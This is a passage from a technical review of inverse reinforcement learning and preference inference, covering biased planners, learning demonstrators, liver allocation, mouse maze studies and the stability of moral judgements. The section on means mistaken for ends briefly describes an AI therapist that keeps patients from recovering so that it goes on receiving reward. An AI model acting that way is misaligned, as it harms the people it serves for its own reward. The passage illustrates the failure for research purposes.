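Evans and colleagues tried the model on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. In one episode the agent heads for the café but goes into a donut store on the way. Under the model, either a lot of noise or Naive planning could explain this, with the café worth more than the donut but not much more in the Naive case. In another episode the agent reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the store, as a Sophisticated planner would. If the agent's knowledge is in doubt, it may instead have taken the longer route because it wanted noodles and did not know that the noodle shop was closed.

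People's explanations were similar to the model's. One group of 120 participants had already seen the agent choose the café and knew that its knowledge was accurate. They rated temptation as the best explanation of both episodes. Another 71 participants without this background wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation below those two.

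A harder test used three episodes, in which the agent ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, even though it chose donuts more often, and 54% of 50 participants agreed. The reported margin was 7 points either way, so opinion could have been evenly split, but the result suggests that many people don't infer preferences just by counting choices.

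Agreement with people is a limited standard because the participants bring their own normative assumptions about what counts as a lapse. The match shows that the model captures how people judge each other, but those judgements could be wrong. Evans and colleagues say finding another standard is a priority. The computation was feasible only because the problem was small enough for the program to try every combination on a grid of possible rewards, beliefs, impatience and noise.

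### Demonstrators who are still learning

Behaviour also changes because people gain experience. Most IRL methods assume a stationary demonstrator, one whose policy stays the same. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) drops this assumption. One of its examples is a listener who can't know how much she enjoys a genre of music until she has tried it. In some environments, a learner is a better source of information about preferences than an expert, even though she makes more mistakes.

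Their smallest example amounts to a machine with two buttons. Button A usually gives an apple and button B usually gives a banana, but with probability ε the machine swaps the fruits. An observer sees a person press a button twice, sees the fruit that comes out, and wants to know which fruit the person prefers. Let the preferred fruit be worth 1 and the other −1, and let β = 1.

A person who knows how the machine works chooses by each button's expected value. If ε = 0.1, button A is worth 0.8 to someone who likes apples and button B is worth −0.8, so each press of A multiplies the observer's odds that she likes apples by about 5. If ε = 0.5, the buttons are worth the same, so she presses at random and the observer learns nothing about her preference.

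A learner starts with no idea what the buttons do, so the observer learns nothing about which fruit she likes from her first press. Suppose she presses A and gets an apple. If she likes apples, she now values A at 1 and B at 0, and presses A again with probability 0.73. If she likes bananas, she values A at −1 and B at 0, and presses A again with probability 0.27. Pressing A again therefore multiplies the odds that she likes apples by 2.7, and pressing B divides them by 2.7. This holds for any ε, because the observer is learning from her reaction to the apple, which doesn't depend on how reliable the buttons are.

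Giles and Chan found the same effect in a simulation designed so that four different reward functions produce identical behaviour once an agent has finished learning. After 500 runs with β = 5, an observer watching a learner was almost certain of the right reward function, while an observer watching an agent that had finished learning knew no more than at the start. But learners aren't always more informative. On a five-by-five grid with 25 candidate reward functions, the learner could be more informative when behaviour was noisy (β = 2), but the agent that had finished learning was more informative when behaviour was less noisy (β = 10).

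In the grid, each candidate reward function started with a probability of 4%. After 181 runs, an observer who mistook a learner for a stationary agent, or a stationary agent for a learner, gave the true one barely more than that. The earliest runs were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting participants rehearse before recording them.

Mistakes about the details of the learning did much less damage. Giles and Chan varied λ, which sets how much a learner relies on the rewards that followed rather than its own running estimates. When the learner's λ was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still assigned the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. All these demonstrators were simulated, so it remains unclear how well such learning rules describe people.

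The observer also needs the learner to try the alternatives. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that if she sticks to one option from the start, the observer cannot tell how she ranks the rest.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method for inferring an agent's rewards from how its policy changes in response to them. It assumes that each reward shifts the policy in proportion to the reward's size, so an observer who knew the policy before and after could solve for the reward. Since the observer sees only actions, the method groups consecutive runs into bundles and estimates one policy for each. Larger bundles provide more data but mix runs made under different policies. The method worked on simple motion-planning problems, but the observer has to know the agent's learning rate, which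 nobody knows for a person.

### Twenty-five years of liver transplants

Professions learn too, over much longer periods. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) studies how the allocation of donated livers changed in records from 1995 to 2020. A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which the agent sees the details of a case, picks an option and receives a reward, but its choice doesn't affect which cases come next. Here each case is a donated liver, and the options are the patients on the waiting list. Eight features describe each match, including age, blood-type mismatch and several laboratory values.

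The true reward is a fixed weighted sum of the features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It has a belief about them, draws one set of weights from that belief, chooses with Boltzmann probabilities as if those weights were correct, and updates the belief based on the outcome. The observer sees only the cases and the choices, and tries to infer the true weights and how the agent's belief changed throughout.

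Hüyük and colleagues offer two algorithms. One assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. It estimates the true weights and the starting belief, samples rewards the agent might have experienced, and repeatedly improves the estimates. The other drops the learning rule and assumes only that beliefs change in small random steps.

To measure accuracy, they combined real patient data with simulated decision-makers whose beliefs they knew. The table gives the average error in the estimated beliefs, so lower is better:

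| Method | Agent updates by Bayes' rule | Agent learns suddenly | Agent learns steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for all features | 0.395 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| One fixed reward function | 0.206 | 0.262 | 0.165 |
| Ten periods, fitted separately | 0.407 | 0.398 | 0.386 |
| Every decision fitted separately | 1.134 | 1.117 | 1.103 |
| Beliefs follow Bayes' rule | 0.140 | 0.234 | 0.153 |
| Beliefs move in small steps | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

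Fitting each period separately did worse than assuming no change, even though the agents did change. Hüyük and colleagues suggest this is because each separate fit has too little data and uses none from neighbouring periods.

When applied to the real records, the small-steps algorithm estimated that creatinine and INR, measures of kidney function and blood clotting, carried little weight in decisions in 2000. Their weight grew over the following years, fell somewhat towards the end of the decade, and has been growing again since 2015. These changes in weight match policy changes that were not part of the algorithm's input. A severity score called MELD, which depends heavily on both measures, came into use in 2002. Exceptions to the score then became more common, until an official cap limited them in 2015.

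This would help a policy-maker who wants to know whether a guideline changed practice, but it is weaker evidence about beliefs. Doctors may have learned which patients benefit most, come to care more about the sickest, or simply followed the new score. The small-steps algorithm can't separate these explanations, because it estimates one drifting set of weights and not the true weights. Its probabilities would be the same whether we called those weights "what the doctors value" or "what the doctors believe". Hüyük and colleagues state that they do not claim to identify anyone's real intentions.

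### When the assumed planner is wrong

All these methods need a roughly correct account of the planner because, by the No Free Lunch theorem, any values can fit the behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. An error in that account can easily go unnoticed. Suppose a woman has a week to send in a form. The tedium of doing it is worth −2 to her, and the benefit, which comes the next day, is worth 5. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so doing it today is worth −2 + 5/2 = 0.5 to her, and doing it tomorrow is worth −2/2 + 5/3 = 0.67. She makes the same calculation every day and so sends the form on the last day. A consistent planner who lost even a little by waiting would send it at once or never. An observer who assumes she is consistent will therefore grow more confident over the first six days that she doesn't care about the form.

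Accuracy is an even worse guide to an agent's values when the agent follows a long plan. A student might revise on 29 evenings for an exam on the thirtieth day. The theory that she enjoys revising is right on 29 of the 30 days. The theory that she wants to pass can easily be less accurate if it is slightly wrong about which evenings she takes off. An assistant that chose the more accurate theory would give her more revision to do after the exam.

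Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given size. They conclude that very mild departures can lead to very large errors. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already shown that nearly all the usual models of behaviour are sensitive to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the error in the reward is not guaranteed to be small, however small the mistake in either.

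For example, an agent's reward could be changed by adding 900 for entering a certain room and subtracting 1,000 at the next step, whatever the agent does there. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 counts the later penalty as 900, so the two changes cancel out and the scheme doesn't affect its behaviour. At γ = 0.91 the penalty counts as 910, and the agent has a reason to stay out. The two amounts can be as large as one likes, so even a tiny difference in γ can matter.

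These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Giles and Chan's more encouraging result for a wrong λ is an average over a few simple reward functions. An observer with good reason to expect simple rewards can hope to do better than the theorems guarantee.

### What unlimited data leaves open

Knowing a person's bias exactly may not be enough to infer their values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates hyperbolic discounting with a gym example. The reward is −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit afterwards, with one step between each. If the discount parameter k is 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. The whole plan is then worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so a Naive agent joins. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it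 goes home. A Sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it never joins.

Now take another Naive agent, which gets 1 from joining, loses 1 by exercising and gets nothing afterwards. Joining is again worth 1 and exercising −1, so both agents join and go home, with the same rate of Boltzmann errors. We could not tell them apart however long we watched them at this gym. But after joining, the first agent would gain 14 by exercising (ignoring the discount) and the second would lose 1, so a trainer who made both exercise would help only the first.

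Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist for every reward function in nearly every environment where each run must end. The two reward functions give the hyperbolic agent the same behaviour but have different best policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the agent's own discount over the first step.

This is a serious problem for Evans and colleagues' approach, because the point of modelling a bias is to work out what the person would want without it. The problem is less serious in their examples because they allow only a few restaurants, with rewards in a fixed range, and show the agent on different maps. The theorem is about a single environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that a second environment can determine the rewards of an exponential discounter, but Skalse and Abate do not extend this result to hyperbolic discounters.

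### Means mistaken for ends

People choose things partly because of what they expect to follow from them. An observer who overlooks this may mistake a step towards a goal for a goal in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can have very bad results.

Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns 0.97 per step on average.

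Suppose an observer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because people are keen to reach it, when its true reward is −1. An agent that maximises this estimate expects 5 per step from staying there for ever and only 1.03 from moving on. It therefore stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of this confusion, however slight, leads to the same result if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

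Standard methods of learning from comparisons can easily lead to this mistake. If people judge a short clip of behaviour partly by where they expect it to lead, but the algorithm assumes that they judge only what the clip shows, the learned reward includes their expectations. This has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist an urge for one minute and never builds up to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and the AI would receive no more reward.

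The proof covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat, but they leave a general theorem to future work.

Confusing means with ends can also make stable values look changeable. The office worker who ate salad for her health stops ordering it after reading that the dressing is mostly sugar. A method that treated salad as one of her ends will wrongly infer that her values have changed.

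### Telling a changed value from a changed belief

Choices that don't depend on a belief can help to separate a change in that belief from a change in values. Suppose the canteen adds a salad without dressing. If the office worker still wants the healthier lunch, and that is worth 1 to her, she picks the plain salad over the burger with probability 0.73. If she now prefers burgers by the same amount, the probability is 0.27. Three plain salads in a row therefore multiply the odds of a changed belief over a changed taste by about 20. A published correction to the article would be another test, since it should return a misled reader to salads but not one who now prefers burgers.

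The timing of a change is weaker evidence of its cause. Giles and Chan's simulated learners change their behaviour in response to outcomes, and each new outcome shifts their estimates less as they gain experience. A sudden change in behaviour when there is nothing new to learn from is therefore more likely to be a change of values. But experience can also change tastes. Someone who comes to like burgers by eating them behaves much like someone who discovers that she liked them all along, and it is hard to see which choices would distinguish the two.

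The plain salad is a good test only if the observer knows which belief may have changed. If the office worker has also read something alarming about lettuce, she will refuse the plain salad too, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she has stopped caring about her health.

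## Mice whose goals change as they explore a maze

A thirsty mouse runs to a water spout, drinks, then runs home. A change in goals, from getting water to going home, explains this more simply than a false belief or a planning error would. Since 2022, researchers have developed several methods that allow for changes in an animal's reward function within a single recording, and they have tested four of them on the same mice.

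The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Two groups of ten mice moved freely through a dark maze for seven hours. The maze branches like a tree, with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends (127 locations in all), and its entrance opens onto the home cage. The experimenters kept one group short of water and placed a port at one dead end that gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. The other group was not short of water and had no port. A mouse made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour, and a thirsty mouse could make the long series of correct turns to the port after only ten rewards.

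These data make a good test because the experimenters know that a thirsty mouse wants water, while the methods use only its movements and a map of the maze.

### Goal maps and changing weights

Ashwood and colleagues call their method dynamic IRL. It describes the mouse's values with a few goal maps, each of which gives every location a number for how rewarding it is. A water map, for example, might give the port 1 and everywhere else 0. The reward at time t is a weighted sum of the maps:

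$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Here K is the number of maps, u_k(s) is the reward that map k gives location s, and α_{k,t} is the weight of that map at time t. If the weight of the water map falls from 5 to 1 while the weight of the home map rises from 1 to 5, the most rewarding place moves from the port to the cage, although neither map has changed.

Since values that could change freely would fit any behaviour, the method restricts how the weights move. Each weight follows a random walk, so it equals the previous weight plus a small random step:

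$$\alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

A small σ makes big jumps very improbable, so the fitted weights tend to change gradually.

The maps also reduce the number of unknowns. A separate reward for each of S locations at each of T time steps would mean S × T unknowns, while K maps and their weights have (S + T) × K. For 127 locations, 20 time steps and two maps, that is 294 unknowns instead of 2,540.

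The mouse follows the Boltzmann rule, using Q-values calculated from its current reward function. It therefore plans as if that function will never change, like the Naive agent, which doesn't foresee its own change of preference. The three later methods share this assumption because they calculate a policy for each goal separately. The assumption would lead to wrong inferences if a mouse drank on its way home because it expected to be thirsty later.

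To fit the model, the algorithm starts from random maps and weights. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps to make the recorded moves more probable, with a penalty for large numbers. It then holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights, with a penalty for large steps, and alternates until the estimates settle. The researchers try many values of K, σ and the other settings, and choose those that best predict trajectories they held back.

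### Water, home and exploration

The weights depend only on the time since the start of a trajectory, so every trajectory in the data set shares the same weight curves. This makes sense only if the trajectories are alike. Ashwood and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to select about 200 similar visits to the maze from each group. They divided the visits into one-second time steps, fitted the model to 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

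For the thirsty mice, using more than two maps did not improve the predictions much. One map gave a large reward at the water port and the other gave a large reward at home. The water map had the higher weight at first, but after about six seconds home became the more rewarding place. A third map only repeated the water map.

The mice with no port also had a home map, but their other map made home very unrewarding and many places in the maze rewarding, especially one near the entrance. Ashwood and colleagues call this an "explore" map because its weight was positive when the mice set out. The location where the other group had its port was worth about the same as anywhere else, as expected for mice that never found water there.

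Dynamic IRL predicted both groups far better than two methods with a fixed reward function. The researchers simulated 200 visits by thirsty mice with each fitted model. The simulated mouse reached the port in 191 visits under dynamic IRL and in none under either fixed-reward method, while the real mice reached it in 199 of 200. A fixed reward for each location does badly because the mouse turns deeper into the maze at a junction on its way in and back towards the entrance on its way out, and a policy that depends only on location has to average the two.

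This is good evidence that location alone does not determine what the mouse does next, but weaker evidence that the mouse's values changed. Ashwood and colleagues suggest that the mouse becomes sated and tired, but six seconds is very quick for fatigue. A single, fixed desire for water might also make the mouse leave the port, which gives no water for the next 90 seconds. An MDP could represent this by including the time since the last drink in the state. A port that never ran dry would help separate the explanations, since a sated mouse would still leave it.

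The method needs over a hundred trajectories, and fitting about 4,000 decisions takes 20 minutes on a laptop. Each goal map has a separate number for every location, so the method may not work for much larger environments.

### Goals that switch

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) replaced the drifting weights with sudden switches. In its method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the animal has several complete reward functions, called intentions, and exactly one is active at each step. The active intention changes by a Markov chain, so the chance of each intention at the next step depends only on the present one. If a thirsty mouse has a 10% chance of switching at each step, it stays thirsty for ten steps on average, whether or not it has found water.

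The method infers the switches and the reward functions together. Given a guess at the reward functions, it calculates how probable each intention was at each step, using the moves before and after. It then refits each reward function mainly to the steps where that intention was probable, updates the switching probabilities, and repeats. Refitting is fast because, under the Boltzmann rule, the difference between two actions' Q-values equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the algorithm gets the rewards from the observed choice frequencies by solving linear equations.

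Zhu and colleagues found two intentions in the thirsty mice's visits, a "thirsty" one that led to the port and a "tired" one that led back to the entrance. The mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than back again. Their method predicted held-out visits better than dynamic IRL did.

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, object that the earlier work on this maze used short visits chosen for their similarity. They instead cut the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, without sorting them. Their method, SWIRL, also switches between reward functions, but it adds two kinds of dependence on the mouse's history. The chance of a switch depends on where the mouse is, so a mouse at the port can be more likely to change goals than one in a corridor. The reward can also depend on the mouse's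 last few locations.

With three goals and a memory of two locations, SWIRL found a water mode, a home mode and an explore mode. In the water mode, reaching the port was highly rewarding wherever the mouse came from. In the explore mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was 0.7 for reaching the port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1 for leaving. This fits the 90-second wait, although the algorithm was given no information about the wait or the port.

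Both additions improved predictions in the maze. In a simulated grid where the researchers knew the true rewards, only the version with both recovered them accurately. But memory requires a lot of computation, because remembering two locations instead of one increases the number of states from 127 to 127² = 16,129. SWIRL took 15 to 30 minutes on a powerful graphics processor with a memory of two locations, and two to three hours on a different processor with a memory of four.

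### A network that tracks the past

In May 2026, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, presented PRISM, which does not need a fixed length of memory. It uses a recurrent neural network, a network that updates an internal summary of everything it has seen so far. At each step the network gives every goal k a weight f_k. The algorithm combines this weight with how well the goal explains the mouse's action:

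$$P(\text{goal } k) = \frac{f_k\, \pi_k(a \mid s)}{\sum_j f_j\, \pi_j(a \mid s)}$$

Here π_k(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s under goal k. Suppose the network gives water a weight of 0.6 and home a weight of 0.4. The mouse then turns towards the port, and this turn has a probability of 0.9 under the water goal and 0.1 under the home goal. The probability that the mouse was seeking water rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 93%.

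The algorithm repeatedly calculates these probabilities for every move, trains the network to reproduce them, and refits each goal's reward function by solving linear equations, as Zhu and colleagues do. For the maze, it also penalises rapid changes in the network's weights. Fitting takes about five minutes on a laptop with a graphics processor.

Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated agent that grows frustrated as it tries to cross a five-by-five grid. A hidden counter c goes up by one each time the agent hits a barrier. The agent switches between crossing the grid and going back to the start with probability 0.15c, capped at 0.9, and each switch resets the counter. A Markov chain over goals can't represent this, because the chance of giving up depends on how many barriers the agent has hit. PRISM predicted the behaviour best, and its estimated probability of giving up rose with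 the hidden counter.

PRISM's advantage in recovering the values was smaller. Its average error was 5.60 for the goal of returning and 2.40 for the goal of crossing, compared with 6.12 and 2.51 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning. A method with only one reward function had an even lower error for crossing, 2.06, but a higher one for returning.

PRISM inferred water, home and explore goals for the thirsty mice, much like SWIRL's. The test log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the held-back moves, was −0.65 for PRISM and −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per move in natural logarithms, as their size suggests, PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, and SWIRL gave it 48%.

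However, the two scores may not be comparable. In the maze, PRISM's network receives the mouse's location and action at each step, including the action that the model has to explain. SWIRL calculates the probability of each goal from earlier steps before it scores the next action. If PRISM's test score uses the network's weights for the same step, those weights already depend on the action being scored.

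Letting the network see each turn before it picks the goal could greatly inflate the model's score. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one goal that favours left with probability 0.9 and another that favours right with the same probability. A forecast made before each turn cannot give the mouse's turns an average probability above 0.5, but a network that has already seen the turn can always pick the matching goal and score 0.9. Testing on held-out data would not expose the problem, because the network sees those turns too. The penalty on rapid goal changes limits the problem in the maze, but Sheng and colleagues set it to zero in their other experiments.

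### Gradual or sudden change

Zhu and colleagues conclude from their better predictions that a mouse's goals change in steps. They also cite another study led by Ashwood, which found that mice alternate between distinct strategies when making perceptual decisions. Dynamic IRL with a large σ could in principle imitate a sudden switch, but increasing σ made little difference in their simulated grid.

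The comparison does not isolate the effect of switching, though. In the same grid, Zhu and colleagues' method predicted better than dynamic IRL even when both had only one goal, so neither could switch. They attribute this to how their method solves for the rewards. Some of the improvement in the maze may have the same cause.

The smooth curves from dynamic IRL also do not show that any single mouse changes gradually. Suppose ten mice each switch abruptly from water to home, one at the third second, one at the fourth, and so on up to the twelfth. The number still seeking water falls by one every second, so a weight curve shared by all ten will slope gently. Zhu and colleagues' own graph of the "thirsty" intention, averaged over 200 visits, also declines gradually.

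A better test is whether successive choices by the same mouse agree. Suppose a mouse reaches two junctions in a row, each with one path to water and one path home, and a mouse with a single goal takes the path towards it with probability 0.9. If half the mice want only water and half want only to go home, a mouse's two choices agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If every mouse is equally drawn to both, each choice is a coin toss and the two agree with probability 0.5. Both theories predict an even split at each junction, so only the agreement between choices can distinguish them. However, real mice may dislike turning round in a narrow corridor, which would make even an undecided mouse look committed.

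Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue for gradual change, although some of them also worked on SWIRL. Their method describes behaviour as a changing mixture of reusable patterns, such as turning and grooming. On video of freely moving mice, it matched human labels better than a method that gives each moment a single label. A mouse can sniff while it walks, but these movements last fractions of a second, and a mouse could blend them smoothly while switching abruptly between goals. Wang and colleagues first divided the maze recordings into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploring, so those results cannot show that the goals themselves blend.

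### How many goals a mouse has

All four methods need the researcher to set the number of goals. For the thirsty mice, the reported number was not always the one that predicted best:

| Method | Goals reported | What happened with more goals |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | 2 | Predictions levelled off |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2 | Predictions improved, but not enough to justify the extra parameters |
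| SWIRL | 3 | Predictions improved up to four goals |
| PRISM | 3 | Predictions were still improving at six goals |

Ke and colleagues kept three goals for simplicity, because a fourth mainly split exploration into two similar modes. PRISM's score rose from −0.87 with one goal to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three partly because the task has two obvious aims, drinking and going home, and partly to match SWIRL. These reasons are sensible, but they rely on what the researchers already believed about mice. Zhu and colleagues see the choice as an advantage because it lets researchers decide how finely to divide an animal's intentions.

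Even with the number of maps fixed, different sets of goals can make the same predictions. Suppose the water map's weight falls from 1 to 0 as the home map's weight rises from 0 to 1. We could replace the two maps with their sum and their difference (water minus home), giving the sum a constant weight of ½ and the difference a weight that falls from ½ to −½. The reward at every location and moment would stay the same, and so would the predictions. The change can therefore be described either as two desires trading places or as a single preference reversing. Dynamic IRL's penalties don't favour either description once the maps have the same overall size. The researchers chose the settings partly for how easy the results were to interpret.

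What looks like a separate goal may also be only a new way of pursuing an old one. Zhu and colleagues studied nine thirsty mice that had to choose between two water spouts. Only one spout gave water at a time, and the water switched to the other spout after the mouse had been choosing well for a while. Models with two or three intentions fit best, and the researchers chose three because they made biological sense. In "exploitation", a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that had not, and it chose correctly 86% of the time. In "disengaged", it chose at random after an error. In "exploration", it switched spouts regardless of the last result. A natural interpretation is that the mouse wanted water throughout and changed its strategy. In that case its planner changed and its reward function did not, but the method has only one planner, so the change appears as a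 new reward function.

PRISM's results for a robot arm raise the same difficulty. Sheng and colleagues applied it to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people moving objects with a remote-controlled arm. They grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four goals, PRISM divided the recordings into recognisable phases that nobody had labelled: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and making small adjustments. But a person who puts a cup on a shelf wants the cup on the shelf the whole time, and grasping it is only a step towards that. Predictions kept improving up to six goals, the most tested, though with five or more the phases became too short to interpret.

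Brain measurements could help show which inferred goals are real. Ke and colleagues also applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena, using data from an earlier experiment that included measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical that responds to reward. The correlations between dopamine and the inferred rewards were 0.48 and 0.40 in two of the five modes, but only 0.04 to 0.27 in the others. This gives some support to two of the reward functions, assuming that dopamine measures what the mouse values. The evidence would be more convincing if the researchers had predicted in advance which modes would match.

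A keeper could correctly predict that a mouse will go home and still not know how to help it, because the prediction is the same whether the mouse wants to rest or is still thirsty. If SWIRL classifies a mouse as being in the home mode, the keeper might open a shortcut to the cage. This would help a mouse that wants to rest, but a thirsty mouse that is going home only because the port is empty would be better off with a second port.

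### Assuming few switches or shared features

The mouse studies assume that goals change in a particular way and fit a model of that change to the behaviour. Shehab and colleagues show that behaviour is too ambiguous to identify time-varying rewards when nothing restricts how they vary, then ask what an observer can recover under weaker assumptions than the mouse studies make. One such assumption is that the reward function stays constant most of the time, so the best explanation is the one with the fewest switches.

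Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the behaviour. It finds the longest final period that a single constant reward function could explain, places a switch where that period begins, and repeats the process on the earlier behaviour. They prove that no other explanation of the policy has fewer switches. The algorithm places each switch as early as the policy allows, but another explanation with the same number of switches might place some of them later.

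Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches in a simulated five-by-five grid with 50 time steps. With samples of behaviour it needed far more data than anyone has on mice:

| Simulated trajectories | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

It needs so many trajectories because it estimates the policy separately for every location at every moment, and it adds a switch only when the data rule out a constant reward with high confidence. With too little data it finds too few switches, so it would probably find none in a few hundred trajectories like those from the maze. The mouse methods work with a few hundred because they assume much more about how goals change.

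The other assumption is that all the rewards are mixtures of a few shared features, as in dynamic IRL, but without a random walk or a fixed number of maps. Shehab and colleagues put each moment's rewards in a column of a table and look for the table with the lowest rank, the one whose columns can be built from the fewest features. Minimising the rank directly is very hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, a related quantity that is much easier to compute. In a simulated grid, this method recovered the true home and water features more cleanly than dynamic IRL did.

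They then tested whether the inferred rewards predicted behaviour in a new environment, where copying the old policy would fail. In a grid with added walls, the true rewards gave the correct behaviour a score of −1.250, and their inferred rewards gave it −1.252. Dynamic IRL scored −1.355, worse than a single fixed reward function at −1.324, though it beat the fixed function in a grid with sticky cells. The comparison was not entirely even, because dynamic IRL could only handle far fewer demonstrations.

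A test of this kind would reveal more about the mice than another improvement in log-likelihood, since all four methods were scored on the same maze used to fit them. One such test would be to move the water port. The water map assigns reward to a particular dead end, so it predicts that a thirsty mouse will keep going there, but a mouse that wants water should change its route once it has found the new port.

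## People whose moral judgements change between sessions

People can explain their choices, but most systems that learn from people record only the choices themselves, often on a single occasion. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked several hundred people the same moral questions in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and found that their answers often changed.

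### Choosing between two kidney patients

Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a donated kidney. Each patient had eight features: the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, years on the waiting list, expected weekly working hours afterwards, alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. In one comparison, patient A has no convictions and did not drink, but is obese and has no children. Patient B has three children and a normal weight, but has two convictions and had one drink a day. The other four features are the same for both.

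Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. The researchers planned five sessions per person, and the average gap between sessions was 45 hours. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. In two of them, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were tied. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients each time so that people would not recognise repeated comparisons.

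It is hard to keep participants in a study over several sessions. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks, only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The results cover the 404, who may be more conscientious than the people who dropped out.

### How often the answers changed

Keswani and colleagues define a person's response stability for a repeated comparison as

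$$RS = \frac{\text{times the person gave their more frequent answer}}{\text{times they saw the comparison}}$$

Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8, and the lowest possible score is 0.5. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, and did so more often when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other. Someone who answered ten times by tossing a coin would depart from their usual answer 38% of the time on average.

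Other studies found similar rates. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study of kidney allocation with up to ten sessions, found that people changed 10 to 18% of their answers to controversial cases. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five, then repeated the question about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8 to 20% of the answers moved from one side of the scale to the other. They point out that people expect a reason when someone reverses a moral judgement, whereas nobody criticises a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next.

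Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often when a comparison was hard for them, when they used many features, and when they took longer to decide. But noise would produce the link with difficulty even if values stayed fixed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person whose scores favour patient A by 2 picks A 88% of the time, while one whose scores favour A by only 0.5 picks A 62% of the time. The second person will change their answer much more often, even though neither person's values have changed.

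### Did the weights change?

The other measure, model stability, compares whole sessions. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a logistic model, which gives every feature a weight and predicts a choice from the weighted differences between the patients. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random comparisons and calculated

$$MS = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

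Model stability is 1 when two models agree on every comparison. If they agree on 85% of the comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, it is (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

Sixty choices are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so the models fitted to two sessions will differ somewhat even if the person's weights never change. That imprecision should be about the same whether the sessions are two days apart or eight, but agreement between the models fell as the gap grew. Although the correlation between gap and agreement was only −0.12, it is unlikely to be chance with this many pairs of sessions, so some people's weights probably changed.

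The repeated comparisons could provide a sharper test, because each appeared twice within a session. Response stability would average about 0.6 both for a person who picks patient A with probability 0.9 in the first two sessions and 0.1 in the next two, and for a person who tosses a coin throughout.

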